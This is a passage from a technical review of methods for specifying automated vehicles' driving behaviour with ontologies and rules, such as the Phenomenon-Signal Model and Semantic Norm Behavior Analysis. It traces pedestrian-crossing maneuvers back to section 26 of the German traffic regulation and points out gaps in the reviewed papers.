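The approach starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people understand signs. On this reading, information alone never explains why someone acts, because its meaning depends on the person's experience and intentions. Someone who has had a bad experience with fire takes it as a sign of danger, while someone else might see it only as a source of heat. In traffic, an experienced driver takes a movement from the right as a sign of a possible right-of-way conflict.

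A machine has no such experience, so its developers have to store the knowledge in it. They can hardly use one driver's experience, since people notice different things. Beck and colleagues give the example of parents whose children cross a road on the way to school. One parent worries about the width of the road, another about the parked cars and a third about the traffic, but they all agree that crossing there is risky for children. Beck and colleagues call this kind of shared knowledge a fact and regard laws as a way to make it objective.

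The model also draws on how lawyers establish facts. A legal norm attaches a consequence to certain circumstances, and a court that cannot observe them directly relies on evidence of them. Engineers similarly measure temperature by the expansion of a liquid. In the model, an indicator is such evidence, and a fact holds only if all the indicators that define it are present. The table applies the steps to a pedestrian.

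| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A sensor reading | Size and position of an object |
| Indicator | A property of the surroundings that measurements can establish | Something the size of a person is beside the stripes |
| Signal | Stored knowledge that connects indicators with a fact | A person beside the stripes wants to cross |
| Fact | An established circumstance that a rule uses as a condition | Somebody wants to use the crossing |
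| Rule | If these facts hold, then do this | If somebody wants to use the crossing, stop |
| Action | What the vehicle does | The car stops |

The third row is again the assumption that anyone near a crossing wants to use it, which is much less reliable than the expansion of a liquid. Beck and colleagues offer their indicators only as examples and don't defend them in depth.

### Structural, behavioural and equivalence rules

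A behavioural rule leads from facts to an action that others can see, such as braking. It always concerns the ego vehicle and can express norm behaviour or target behaviour. Other road users appear only in structural rules, which describe how a scene can develop: who can see which area from where, and where each object may move next.

Structural rules also cover the step from indicators to a fact, for which Beck and colleagues developed a small calculus. Let s be a sequence of indicators, such as "cyclist, on the crossing". If the car has measured all of them, this is a capture, written ?s. The established fact is !s. The signal, which the car must already have in store, is ?⁻¹s !s. When the car combines the capture with the signal, ? and ?⁻¹ cancel each other and only the fact remains:

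```
?s ?⁻¹s !s  =  !s
```

The model applies Husserl's idea by giving a capture consequences only when the car has a matching signal. Without one, nothing cancels, and the capture remains a measurement. Two cars with identical sensors could therefore measure the same cyclist, and only one might recognise a fact.

Equivalence rules replace one description with another that has the same effect. For example, if the car is directly in front of the zone that contains the crossing, "there is a crossing in that zone" can become "there is a crossing ahead". This is useful when one of the two is easier to measure.

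The model treats driving along an open road as an equilibrium, not an action, even though the driver has to keep a foot on the accelerator. The car continues in this equilibrium until a behavioural rule applies.

### A cyclist at the crossing

The worked example has a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian crossing. Beck and colleagues divide the intersection into zones, which the two pass through in this order:

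```
car:      b2 -> b1 -> r1
cyclist:  g2 -> g1 -> r1
```

The crossing is in r1. From b2 the car can observe g2 and r1, but from b1 it can observe only r1. No rule lets it observe g1, so the cyclist is out of sight there. Beck and colleagues then build a graph in four steps, which a program could also carry out:

1. Enter the starting conditions as nodes. The crossing is in r1, the car is driving in b2 and the cyclist is in g2.
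2. Apply every rule whose conditions all hold, and add the results as new nodes.
3. Repeat this until no more rules apply.
4. If necessary, delete the paths that don't lead to an action.

Structural rules move the car to b1, and the cyclist to g1 and then onto the crossing. From b1 the car can capture the cyclist in r1. Combined with the stored signal, this yields the fact that a cyclist is on the crossing, and a behavioural rule then makes the car stop. On other paths, the structural rules move both of them into r1, and a further rule counts two things in the same zone as a collision.

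Every path that ends in braking goes through a capture and a fact, while the paths that end in a collision go through neither. A developer can see from this that the car must be able to detect a cyclist on the crossing and recognise what that means. The collision is still in the graph, and Beck and colleagues say the developer would need to add or modify rules to make it unreachable. A manufacturer that wanted to save the cost of forming facts would need rules that lead straight from a capture to braking.

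The graph has no direct connection with time, which limits what a developer can conclude from it. If the car and the cyclist each advance one zone per step, they arrive on the crossing together, and the car is never in b1 while the cyclist is in r1. So whether the car has a chance to brake depends on speeds the graph doesn't contain. A careful driver would remember seeing the cyclist in g2 and slow down. That requires a prediction, and Beck and colleagues leave predictions out to keep the example simple.

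### Does the cyclist have priority?

Beck and colleagues label the stopping rule an StVO rule, after the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, the German Road Traffic Regulation, and say they simplified it somewhat. But section 26 of the regulation doesn't give priority to people cycling across a pedestrian crossing. According to a 2011 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, it requires all vehicles except rail vehicles to let pedestrians and wheelchair users cross. Oberschleißheim, a municipality near Munich, tells residents that cyclists often ride across because they mistakenly believe cars have to let them. A cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

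Road markings can add to the confusion. According to the Bundestag's researchers, the rules do not generally allow a cycle crossing next to a pedestrian crossing on a priority road, yet some cities, such as Cologne, have marked such crossings.

A car should still stop for a cyclist who is already on the crossing, because drivers have a general duty not to injure others. So the example gives the wrong reason for the right action. This becomes a problem if a developer reuses the rule. The rule applies only at pedestrian crossings, so it would not cover a cyclist who rides across the road elsewhere, although the car has to avoid that collision too.

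The rule could also make the car stop for a cyclist who is waiting beside the crossing and has no priority. One of the two stopping rules that Beck and colleagues print places the cyclist there, in g1, where the car cannot see them, but their description of the graph puts the cyclist on the crossing.

### A grid that moves with the car

Salem and colleagues kept the facts and rules but wrote them in OWL and SWRL. Their behaviour specification ontology has six main classes: Maneuver Option, Zone, Knowledge Source, Fact, Mission and Characteristic. The developer can link a maneuver option to a knowledge source, which is a document such as the traffic regulation. A mission is the ego vehicle's goal in the scenario, such as following the road. The Characteristic class has the same name as the class for varying features in the operational domain ontology.

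The zones connect the two ontologies. The operational domain ontology contains the sign, the pedestrian and the car, and the developer places each of them in one of twelve cells around the ego vehicle:

```
EgoFront2Left1    EgoFront2Straight    EgoFront2Right1
EgoFront1Left1    EgoFront1Straight    EgoFront1Right1
EgoLeft           Ego                  EgoRight
EgoRear1Left1     EgoRear1Straight     EgoRear1Right1
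```

The zones in Beck and colleagues' example are fixed to the road, so the crossing is always in r1. The grid here moves with the car, so a developer can write a rule about "the cell straight ahead" once and use it on any street without first dividing up the intersection. But the same crossing is two cells ahead in one scene and one cell ahead in a later one. A rule that mentions only the farther cell no longer applies when the car gets closer, so the developer has to write another rule for the nearer cell or restrict the specification to the starting scene.

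The cells have no length in metres. Whether a pedestrian is "near" a crossing depends only on which cells the two occupy, so placing the pedestrian one cell further back changes that fact. The grid has only one row of cells behind the car. This is enough for a pedestrian crossing, but a developer modelling a lane change on a motorway would want to represent a fast motorcycle further back. Salem and colleagues describe the grid as relatively minimal and expect developers to refine it to suit their scenarios.

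### Twelve pairs of maneuvers

The four longitudinal maneuvers (start, stop, follow the desired speed, follow a target vehicle) and the three lateral ones (keep lane, change lane, pass) make twelve pairs, but not all of them are sensible. "Keep lane" goes with any of the four. "Change lane and stop" suits a car pulling over onto the hard shoulder, but not much else. "Pass and follow the target vehicle" is contradictory if the target is the vehicle being passed, though it could describe a car that follows another as both overtake a tractor. "Pass and stop" has no obvious use.

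The vocabulary lacks some useful maneuvers, including slowing down and turning. Section 26 requires drivers to approach an occupied crossing at moderate speed and to wait if necessary. "Stop" covers the waiting, but nothing covers the slower approach. A developer could lower the desired speed, but the maneuver option would then have the same name before and after the change.

The list comes from *Zum Fahrmanöverbegriff im Kontext automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, a 2021 technical report by Jatzkowski, Nolte and colleagues at the same institute. They reviewed the German and English literature and found no agreed definition of a driving maneuver and no agreed set of maneuvers. Some definitions are so broad that switching on the headlights would count. Jatzkowski and colleagues worry most that teams will misunderstand each other's terms. Engineers discover incompatible data formats when they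 connect the components, but if the formats match and the teams mean different things by "maneuver", nobody may notice until late in the integration, or at all.

The main disagreement is whether a maneuver is a change or a state. In everyday language it is a change. In an experiment that Jatzkowski and colleagues describe, volunteers asked to identify a vehicle's maneuvers named lane changes but generally not following a lane or another car. Most researchers now treat a maneuver as a state, so keeping a lane is also a maneuver and the vehicle is always performing one. Several who define it as a change still list "following" as a maneuver.

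How a model defines a maneuver affects what happens when the developer has forgotten a rule. In Beck and colleagues' model, a car to which no behavioural rule applies drives on. Salem and colleagues treat a maneuver as a state, so the reasoner has to derive "keep the lane and follow the desired speed" like any other option. If it derives nothing, the specification has a visible gap that a developer who checks the results can find. Salem and colleagues' convention therefore seems better for a safety document.

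The motorway ontology of Bagschik and colleagues uses an older list of maneuvers. They state that there are nine but name only eight: drive up, follow, approach, pass, lane change, turn, turn back and safe stop. "Approach" is separate from "follow" because the rear vehicle is faster when it approaches.

The standards body SAE International has published its own vocabulary, *Ontology and Lexicon for Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicle Behaviors and Maneuvers* (J3164, 2023). It covers the automated vehicle's maneuvers in routine driving but not those of other road users. It assumes left-hand-drive vehicles and right-hand traffic, so it would need adjusting for Britain or Japan. SAE International wanted to clarify which behaviours people should expect from an automated vehicle, and in which context, without restricting the vehicle's design.

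*Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (BSI Flex 1891, 2025), from the British standards body BSI, covers more than Salem and colleagues' maneuver options. It applies to the automated vehicle and to other road users, and divides behaviour into signalling, positioning and manoeuvre. BSI invited comments on this first version until the end of July 2025. At a pedestrian crossing, an engineer could use the three headings to describe separately that the car stops (manoeuvre), that it stops short of the stripes (positioning), and that the pedestrian raises a hand to thank the driver (signalling). Salem and colleagues' options express only that the car stops. They also leave out the indicator, which German drivers must use before changing lanes.

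BSI explicitly leaves out how to select behaviours for a scenario. A developer can take the names of behaviours from its taxonomy, but still needs rules for choosing the right behaviour in each scene.

### From an object in a cell to a maneuver

Salem and colleagues set out the general pattern of their rules in SWRL. In slightly shortened form it looks like this:

```
(1) is_in(?entity, ?zone) ^ Perception_fact(?f)
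      -> fact_applies(?f, true)

(2) fact_applies(?f, true) ^ fact_applies(?g, true) ^ Fact(?h)
      -> fact_applies(?h, true)

(3) fact_applies(?h, true) ^ ManeuverOption(?m)
      -> maneuver_applies(?m, true)
```

Rule 1 derives a perception fact from an object in a cell, for example that the car has captured a sign. Rule 2 derives a further fact from the facts that apply, for example that there is a valid pedestrian crossing. Rule 3 derives a maneuver option from a fact.

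These are templates and would be useless if run unchanged. One lamp post in any cell would make every perception fact apply, then every other fact and every maneuver option, including stopping and driving on at the same time. To get a working rule, the developer has to replace the general classes with specific ones, so that a particular fact applies only when a particular sign is in a particular cell.

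The fact appears on both sides of the arrow because SWRL rules cannot create individuals. The developer enters an individual for each fact in advance, and the rule only gives it the value "true". Nothing in the pattern gives it the value "false". Until a rule applies, the fact is unknown, so the developer needs a separate fact to state that a crossing is empty.

Rule 1 is much simpler than the corresponding part of the Phenomenon-Signal Model because an object in the right cell counts as captured whether or not the car can see it. This fits Salem and colleagues' decision to leave sensor uncertainty out of the specification. But a hidden area can be a reason to drive differently even for a car with perfect sensors. For the specification to make the car slow down beside a van that blocks the view of the pavement, the developer has to add the blocked view as a separate fact.

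The pattern also omits the mission. Salem and colleagues say that the mission determines which maneuver options the ego vehicle can take, but none of the rules they print includes a mission as a condition.

### Facts that belong to nobody

Salem and colleagues' published rules for the pedestrian crossing represent a pedestrian's intention to cross as a fact about the whole scene, with no variable for the pedestrian. This causes no problem in their scenarios, which have only one pedestrian each, but the rules cannot distinguish between two pedestrians.

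Suppose a developer makes the crossing intention depend on two facts: a pedestrian is near the crossing, and a pedestrian is watching the traffic. A woman stands near the crossing with her back to the road, waiting for a friend. Further along, a man at a bus stop is watching the traffic for his bus. The first fact is true of her and the second of him, so the reasoner derives that a pedestrian intends to cross, although neither of them does.

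In this case, the defect only makes the car stop unnecessarily. It would be dangerous in a rule that allows the car to continue once a pedestrian has waved it through, because one adult's wave would also count for a child on the other side of the road. An engineer investigating a stop afterwards could trace it to a rule but not to a person. The rules also couldn't determine in a later scene whether the person who wanted to cross has reached the other side, if somebody else has arrived in the meantime.

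A developer could avoid this by replacing the fact with a relation between individuals:

```
Pedestrian(?p) ^ Crossing(?c) ^ isNear(?p, ?c)
  -> wantsToUse(?p, ?c)
```

This still assumes that everyone near the crossing wants to cross, but the reasoner now derives this intention for each person separately, and further conditions can refer to the same ?p. However, an OWL relation connects only two things. To record that a particular car has to stop for a particular pedestrian at a particular crossing, the developer would have to add an individual for the encounter by hand.

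### Ontologies that run in the car

Engineers had used rules about particular road users ten years earlier, in an ontology that ran while the car was moving. Armand, Filliat and Ibañez-Guzman (2014), in *Ontology-Based Context Awareness for Driving Assistance Systems*, wanted an assistance system to know which objects the driver should be aware of. They wrote 14 SWRL rules based on French traffic law. One of these says that a vehicle about to reach a stop intersection has to stop there, and for a vehicle v1 and an intersection stop1 the reasoner derives

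```
hasToStop(v1, stop1)
```

They first tested the rules on a scene that they had entered by hand, with three cars in a row. At 50 km/h, a car counts as following another if it is within 3 seconds of it (42 metres), and as about to reach something if it would get there within 5 seconds (70 metres). A pedestrian counts as close to a crossing within 3 metres. The distances are from the rear car, in which the system runs:

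```
rear car              0 m
middle car           30 m
pedestrian           55 m
pedestrian crossing  56 m
front car            65 m
stop intersection    85 m
```

The front car is 20 metres from the intersection, so it has to stop there. The middle car is 35 metres behind it and has to stop behind it, and the rear car has to stop behind the middle car. The pedestrian is a metre from the crossing, so the middle and rear cars have to decelerate. Armand and colleagues call this a chain reaction. It could not be derived from facts that apply to the whole scene, because "a car has to stop" does not specify which car, or which other car it has to stop behind.

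Their rule for following is readable but, as printed, wrong. It stores the difference between two distances in one variable but compares a different variable with the threshold. Even if the names matched, the rule sets no lower limit for the difference, so the front car would also count as following the middle one. The results they report are sensible, so they presumably ran a different version.

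They then drove a test car on closed roads behind another vehicle, towards a pedestrian and a stop intersection. Sensors supplied the positions of the vehicle ahead and the pedestrian, and a digital map supplied the crossing and the intersection. The reasoner identified the pedestrian as relevant when the leading car was about to reach them, whereas a conventional system, according to Armand and colleagues, would have done so only once the leading car had passed. Reasoning took 71 milliseconds on average on an ordinary laptop, compared with the half second between new satellite positions. They still recommend running the reasoner separately from the rest of the system and adding to the ontology sparingly, because reasoning over a larger ontology takes longer.

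Bagschik and colleagues report that Leonie, a Braunschweig test vehicle, made decisions on the road using an ontology that Ulbrich and colleagues programmed in C++.

The reasoner for a specification has no such time limit and could run overnight. Its A-Box comes from a developer instead of from sensors, so a pedestrian is missing because nobody thought of one, not because a camera failed. A false assumption in the specification can also affect every car built to it, whereas a false sensor reading affects one car for a moment.

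A developer who wanted to use Armand and colleagues' rules in a specification would have to separate what a vehicle must do from what it is predicted to do. Armand and colleagues assume that vehicles obey the traffic rules and that pedestrians cross at crossings, so "has to stop" serves as both a duty and a prediction. This may be enough for an assistance system, because the driver is still watching the road, but an automated vehicle also needs a rule for a car that has to stop and doesn't. In addition, hasToStop(v1, stop1) identifies the vehicle and the intersection, but not the provision of French law that requires the stop.

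## How is a maneuver traced back to a legal or other source?

German traffic law requires drivers to let people cross, but it does not mention "keep the lane and stop", cells around the vehicle or captured signs. Somebody has to translate, and in doing so makes decisions that nobody can read off the finished rules. The Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis is a procedure for recording these decisions. Salem and colleagues divide it into four activities:

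1. Choose the knowledge sources and analyse what they demand.
2. Model the facts and relations in the ontologies.
3. Write rules that lead from the facts to maneuver options.
4. Check the result, first with a reasoner for contradictions, then with experts who judge whether the derived behaviour is what the sources demand.

Developers alternate between modelling and writing rules because they often notice a missing concept only when they need it in a rule. The final check can also lead them back to earlier work, in one of three loops. If the rules contradict each other or lack detail, the developers rewrite them. If the rules are consistent but the ontology lacks something that matters in a scene, they add the concept. Salem and colleagues (2022) reserve the outermost loop for cases in which the rules and concepts are in order but people still doubt that the derived behaviour is what they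 want. The developers then re-examine their sources and may add new ones.

Since the reasoner detects only contradictions, experts have to go through the scenes themselves to find a missing concept or an overlooked court ruling.

### Norms, and how to read them

Some knowledge sources state norms, as the Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) does for the pedestrian crossing. Others, such as legal commentaries, monographs and textbooks on legal method, help people interpret those norms. Court rulings do both, since a judge decides what a driver should have done and explains how to read the regulation.

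Recording a regulation separately from the rulings that interpret it is useful because the two change at different times. A new ruling can change what "recognisably" means while the wording of the regulation stays the same. A developer who has recorded only "StVO" as the source would then have no reason to look at the rule again.

The same document can also serve different purposes for different readers. The Umweltministerium NRW, the environment ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, has issued a decree on how road authorities should lay out pedestrian crossings. The stripes must be white, or yellow if they are temporary, for example at roadworks. The decree is a norm for road authorities, but it also helps developers determine what counts as sign 293 (the stripes), because software that accepts only white stripes would miss a temporary crossing at roadworks.

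### Section 26 in four steps

German lawyers learn to analyse a case in a fixed order called the *Gutachtenstil* (legal opinion style). Salem and colleagues adopt it because it leaves a written record of interpretations and assumptions.

The opinion opens with a premise (*Obersatz*), which is a neutral question about the case. Lawyers usually ask a yes-or-no question, but Salem and colleagues ask which duties the driver has, in order to discover the relevant facts and rules. In the definition, the lawyer collects the relevant norms and the conditions under which each applies. German lawyers call these conditions the norm's *Tatbestand*. The 2024 paper translates this as "legal offense", which can mislead English readers because a *Tatbestand* need not involve any wrongdoing. Here, the *Tatbestand* is the presence of a pedestrian crossing.

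In the subsumption, the lawyer compares these conditions with the case. The inference is a syllogism:

```
If the conditions T hold, the legal consequence R follows.
T holds in this case.
Therefore R follows in this case.
```

The table applies the four steps to a car approaching a T-junction as a pedestrian heads for the crossing. Salem and colleagues state most of the assumptions in the right-hand column explicitly and leave the rest implicit.

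| Step | Section 26 in this scene | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Which duties does the driver of the ego vehicle have under section 26? | The car drives on public roads in German towns. Rules for human drivers also apply to it. |
| Definition | Drivers must let pedestrians cross if they recognisably want to use the crossing. Sign 293 (the stripes) marks a crossing, and sign 350 (the blue sign) points it out. | Section 26 and its administrative guideline are sufficient as sources. |
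| Subsumption | Both signs are present, so there is a crossing. The car and a pedestrian are near it. The pedestrian wants to use it. | The crossing is in a built-up area, as German rules require. Being near a crossing shows an intention to cross. |
| Result | The driver must let the pedestrian cross, and therefore approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary. | Stopping is necessary here. |

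Salem and colleagues found the definition especially useful for communication between lawyers and engineers. Lawyers need the facts to decide whether a norm applies, and engineers need them to connect the objects in a scene with a maneuver.

A written definition is also easy to compare with its source, and this one is incomplete. Section 26 protects wheelchair users as well as pedestrians, but the 2022 paper replaces them with an ellipsis when it quotes the provision, and the 2024 paper doesn't mention them. Under the guideline, the blue sign is usually unnecessary on approaches where drivers already have to give way. Since Salem and colleagues require both signs for a valid crossing, a car on such an approach might not recognise the crossing.

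Section 26 also contains duties that do not arise in this scene. Verkehrsplanungsamt Nürnberg, the city's transport planning office, reproduces them in its leaflet *Merkblatt zur Benutzung von Zebrastreifen* (2008). Drivers must not overtake at a crossing, and in stalled traffic they must not drive onto it if they would have to wait there. The premise covers only duties in the scene, so Salem and colleagues were right to leave these out. But it would be misleading to record section 26 as analysed, because these duties have not been covered.

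### Does standing near a crossing show an intention to cross?

The inference that the car has to stop depends on the assumption about the pedestrian's intention. Salem and colleagues made this assumption to avoid consulting more sources for an example, and they name court rulings, traffic observations and prediction models as ways to refine or refute it. In the 2024 paper, they add that the assumption may be sensible for their scenarios but would probably need revisiting on a larger scale.

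Two Austrian cases illustrate what court rulings could contribute. Austria has its own traffic code, also abbreviated StVO, which similarly protects people who recognisably want to use a crossing. According to one decision, published by the legal database Jusline, drivers who are in doubt must at least at first assume that a person intends to cross, and must also watch the area beside the crossing. In the other case, also on Jusline, a driver did not dispute failing to stop for a group of people standing at the edge of the pavement and facing the other side of the road.

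The presumption in the first decision supports a rule that makes the car stop for anyone near the crossing. The second case suggests that the rule could be more selective if it used a further fact, the direction people are facing.

But according to the first decision, a driver gains no right to continue when a pedestrian steps back because the car isn't slowing down, since the protection would otherwise be worthless. A developer refining the rule could easily get this wrong by inferring intention from the pedestrian's movement alone. The car would keep its speed, the pedestrian would give up, and the software would classify the pedestrian as not wanting to cross.

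Neither case binds a German court, so a German developer could use them to find questions but would then have to look for German rulings that answer them.

### From "stop" back to section 26

With the analysis written down, somebody who asks why the car stopped can work backwards from the maneuver. The table shows the main chain for the pedestrian's intention. (A parallel branch leads from the valid crossing through the two signs to the guideline.)

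| Link | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Maneuver option | Keep the lane and stop | Ontology (OWL) |
| Rule | If somebody intends to use the crossing, stop | Rule language (SWRL) |
| Fact | Somebody intends to use the crossing | Ontology |
| Rule | If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, somebody intends to use it | Rule language |
| Interpretation | Being near the crossing counts as recognisably wanting to use it | Prose |
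| Provision | Section 26(1) of the StVO | Prose, with a reference in the ontology |

A program can process the first four links, but the interpretation exists only in the legal opinion, which Salem and colleagues write in natural language. The link from a maneuver option to its knowledge source leaves this interpretation out, so a query could return "section 26" as the reason for stopping, but not the assumption that somebody near the crossing wants to cross.

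If a court rejects the assumption, the developer would want a list of every rule that relies on it, perhaps including rules for bus stops and school entrances that another team wrote. The reasoner cannot produce this list because the assumption is not in the ontology. The developer could give each assumption its own entry there and link the affected rules to it. The argument for the assumption could stay in prose, where lawyers can read it.

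Attaching the source to the maneuver causes a similar difficulty. A car also keeps its lane and stops at a red light, where section 26 is irrelevant. If the developer reuses one entry for the maneuver and links it to both section 26 and the red-light provision, a query returns both reasons for every stop. Linking the source to the rule that applied would be safer.

Developers can also follow the chain from the provision to the maneuvers. In the 2022 paper, Salem and colleagues split section 26(1) into short rules in ordinary German and link each rule to its source passage before coding it. This makes it easy to spot a passage without a rule, such as the duty to approach at moderate speed.

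The references also need dates. The 2022 paper uses the 2013 version of the StVO and the 2021 version of the guideline. The official consolidated text of the StVO, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), lists amendments up to 30 January 2026, and the government revised the guideline in April 2025. Most amendments will not affect a given rule, but a developer can check whether one does only if the record identifies the version used.

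### When lawyers and engineers mean different things

Even a complete chain can contain a misunderstanding, because the system's interpretation of a traffic rule may differ from the legal one. In *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use the term "congruence problem" for the problem of making the two match. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022).

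They start from an old model of language that distinguishes a symbol, such as the word "vehicle", from the concept behind it and the things to which it refers. Let S₁ and S₂ be the words that two people use, and let C₁(s) and C₂(s) be the sets of things that each of them means by the word s. Their interpretations are congruent if

```
C₁(s) = C₂(s)   for every word s in both S₁ and S₂
```

Suppose a legal expert counts trams as vehicles, and an engineer trains the camera software on recordings that contain only cars and lorries. Both agree with the rule "keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead", but the finished car may not keep its distance from a tram. A reasoner would not detect the mismatch, because the ontology contains the word "vehicle" only once and uses it consistently. Requirements engineers, programmers and testers also work with the rule between the legal expert and the finished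 car, and each may understand the word differently.

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise the parts of the StVO that apply to motorway driving. They identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The lawyers explained each term using simpler ones until they reached something the car could presumably observe. If both sides agree on the simplest terms and on how to combine them, they should also agree on the rest.

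The work required more than 600 terms. The team could not fully define nearly 60 of them, about half because the legal concept was vague. These terms, fewer than a tenth of the total, left 38 per cent of the formalised rules incomplete.

One of these terms is the word "generally" in section 4, under which the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. There are exceptions, for instance for convoys and for cars that are moving off after waiting in traffic, but nobody can list them all. The team therefore wrote two versions of the rule. In simplified form:

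```
certainly obeyed:    if neither vehicle is in a convoy,
                     the distance is large enough

certainly violated:  neither vehicle is in a convoy,
                     the speed is above 10 m/s,
                     and the distance is too small
```

For example, a car that moves off in a traffic jam at 5 m/s, very close to the car ahead, meets neither condition, because its distance is too small for the first and its speed too low for the second. The program gives no verdict, and a lawyer has to decide. This seems a good way to handle a vague term, since the formula has a gap where the law leaves room for judgement, but somebody has to look at every case in the gap.

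Vagueness was one of six obstacles the team describes. Another was justifying the assumption that the car can observe the simplest terms. The team assumed that the car can recognise a vehicle from a short explanation in words. If anyone questioned that explanation, the team would have to define "machine" and "transportation" as well. There were also several sources of uncertainty. An engineer may forget that the stopping distance depends on the weather, a rain sensor may be wrong, and even a good sensor can only estimate how slippery the road is.

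Words and rules also affect each other. "Distance" can mean a gap in space or in time, and two rules can require incompatible actions unless one has priority. The remaining obstacles are aligning everyone involved, as in the tram example, and traceability. With so many rules and definitions, a team that finds the car too close to a tram needs a record that leads back to the definition used for the training data.

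In the team's experience, the system's judgements cannot match the law perfectly. Their weaker aim is that when the system judges its behaviour lawful, a legal expert would nearly always agree. The system may then be stricter than the law. A car at a crossing would sometimes stop unnecessarily, which is annoying but preferable to failing to stop when the law requires it.

### The legal objection

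Some German lawyers doubt that traffic law should be formalised at all. Salem and colleagues report that the objection concerns "undefined legal terms", such as "recognisably", which lawmakers leave open. These terms keep the law flexible and allow it to develop, because courts can apply them to cases that nobody foresaw, but they also create legal uncertainty. The usual methods of interpretation are limited with such terms and do not always give results as precise as those in the natural sciences. Salem and colleagues accept that legal scholars do not generally regard formalising law as permissible. Their co-author Hans Steege is a lawyer who has written a book on the limits of applying law automatically.

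They reply that they do not claim to guarantee compliance with the law. The formal rules represent one interpretation of the law, and the record shows the assumptions behind it. If the car breaks the law, people can challenge those assumptions.

This convincingly answers the objection that the formula replaces the law. A developer can also hardly avoid fixing an interpretation, because a car will either stop or not stop for somebody two metres from the crossing. That is true whether its behaviour comes from a written rule or from a neural network trained on recorded driving, and the written rule at least makes the threshold explicit.

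But the reply only partly answers the objection. A court considers all the circumstances of one case after the event, whereas the rule applies the same interpretation to every car until the company changes it. The record is also useful only to those who can see it. Salem and colleagues expect developers to need it as a basis for argument with institutions inside and outside the company. The method doesn't cover whether an injured pedestrian could demand to read it.

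### An ontology of lane markings

A source can support a maneuver even if it contains no driving rules. In *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, Grabowski and Wang use the German technical specifications for lane markings, which specify what road builders should paint and where. For example, a thin line is 15 centimetres wide on motorways and 12 centimetres wide on other roads.

The motive for tracing maneuvers to the law is that software trained on recorded driving also learns people's mistakes. Drivers in Germany must leave at least 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist in a built-up area and 2 metres elsewhere, but many don't know the rule or ignore it. An automated car therefore needs to use the distance set by law, and it needs to know whether it is in a built-up area. If satellite positioning fails, road markings may help it work that out.

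Much of the specification consists of tables, which Grabowski and Wang turned into three hierarchies: the type of marking, its visible form and the area in which it may appear. They had to keep type and form apart because a thin solid line can be the edge of a lane, a road, a cycle lane or a parking space. They then added their classes to ASAM's OpenXOntology, a general traffic ontology with 347 classes. They had to rebuild some of it because it classed every lane marking as a lane divider, including stop lines, which run across the lane.

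One test queried the system for the areas where certain markings can appear. For a stop line, it returned junctions, built-up areas and roads outside built-up areas, but not motorways. For a guiding line (a type of broken line), it returned all five areas in the ontology, so detecting one does not help the car determine its location. The absence of motorways from the first result does not rule out stop lines there, because under the open-world assumption only an explicit statement could do so.

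In the other test, the system had to identify a broken line. A line with 1-metre dashes and 2-metre gaps guides cyclists, while one with 3-metre dashes and 6-metre gaps guides cars in towns. The ratio is the same, so a camera with no sense of scale could confuse them. A rule resolves this by means of the neighbouring lane:

```
If the lane to the right of the line is a cycle lane,
the line is a cycle guiding line.
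```

The answer was correct but took more than 10 seconds, which is much too slow for a moving car. The questions about areas took less than a tenth of a second. Grabowski and Wang attribute the delay to their hardware and to the more than 2,000 axioms in the combined ontology.

They argue that explicit rules make decisions easy to trace, but the rules they print do not cite passages in the specification. They describe these rules as common-sense knowledge in accordance with the specification. A reviewer would therefore struggle to separate what the specification requires from what they added.

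The marking specification dates from 1980 and was revised in 1993. A newer document has covered motorways since 2019, and replacements for other roads were in preparation when Grabowski and Wang wrote. Some streets are older than the first edition and may not follow it. An outdated specification is a particular problem here because the ontology uses it to infer what is on the road. If a road builder ignores it, the car may be wrong about where it is, whereas the duty in section 26 to let pedestrians cross still exists even if a driver breaks it.

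### Reasons that are not laws

Salem and colleagues define norm behaviour as also resulting from social and ethical needs. They name the recommendations of the German ethics committee as a possible source, although their example uses only law. They also mention that local driving styles would require different expertise than legal texts do.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, to collect such reasons. They asked what a vehicle should consider when it plans a maneuver and which moral aspects matter. From the answers they derived 13 categories of reasons, including compliance with the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and cultural norms.

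They separated the recommended behaviour ("slow down near pedestrians") from the reason for it (the safety of vulnerable road users), and recorded whose reason it was, for example a passenger's or a lawmaker's. This resembles the link between a maneuver option and a knowledge source. Recording whose reason it is would also be a useful addition to the ontology, because a passenger's wish to arrive on time and a lawmaker's ban on overtaking do not have the same standing.

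The experts linked the law to social expectations. One thought that an automated car should stop at a red light even if there is no danger, because this shows respect for shared norms. Another said that the car should adapt to customs about who gives way, which differ between places. A third wanted it to uphold legal standards even where local habits are unsafe. A developer who entered both laws and customs as sources would have to decide which local customs count as unsafe.

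The experts also discussed a scene in which an automated car is behind a cyclist who is riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and a double yellow line prohibits overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the legal rule. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to develop a framework that allows limited departures from the law if strict compliance would undermine important values and somebody can justify the departure.

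In a similar case, Salem and colleagues let a car cross a solid line around an obstacle and appeal to necessity, a provision the developer could cite even if a court might reject it. No such provision covers the passenger's meeting, so a developer could cite only the opinion of some experts, which is weak authority for breaking a traffic rule. The group of experts was small, and some categories, such as environmental responsibility, came from a single person.

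Salem and colleagues judge a source's validity by whether the relevant stakeholders accept its selection. Acceptance is easy to defend for the StVO. For an interview, an ethics report or a local custom, the developer would first have to establish who the stakeholders are, and cyclists and passengers might disagree about whether to accept the source. The developer would also need a method for interpreting these sources, since the four steps of a legal opinion require a norm with conditions and a consequence, and a rule like "Drive courteously" has neither.

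## What happened when the method was tried on a pedestrian crossing?

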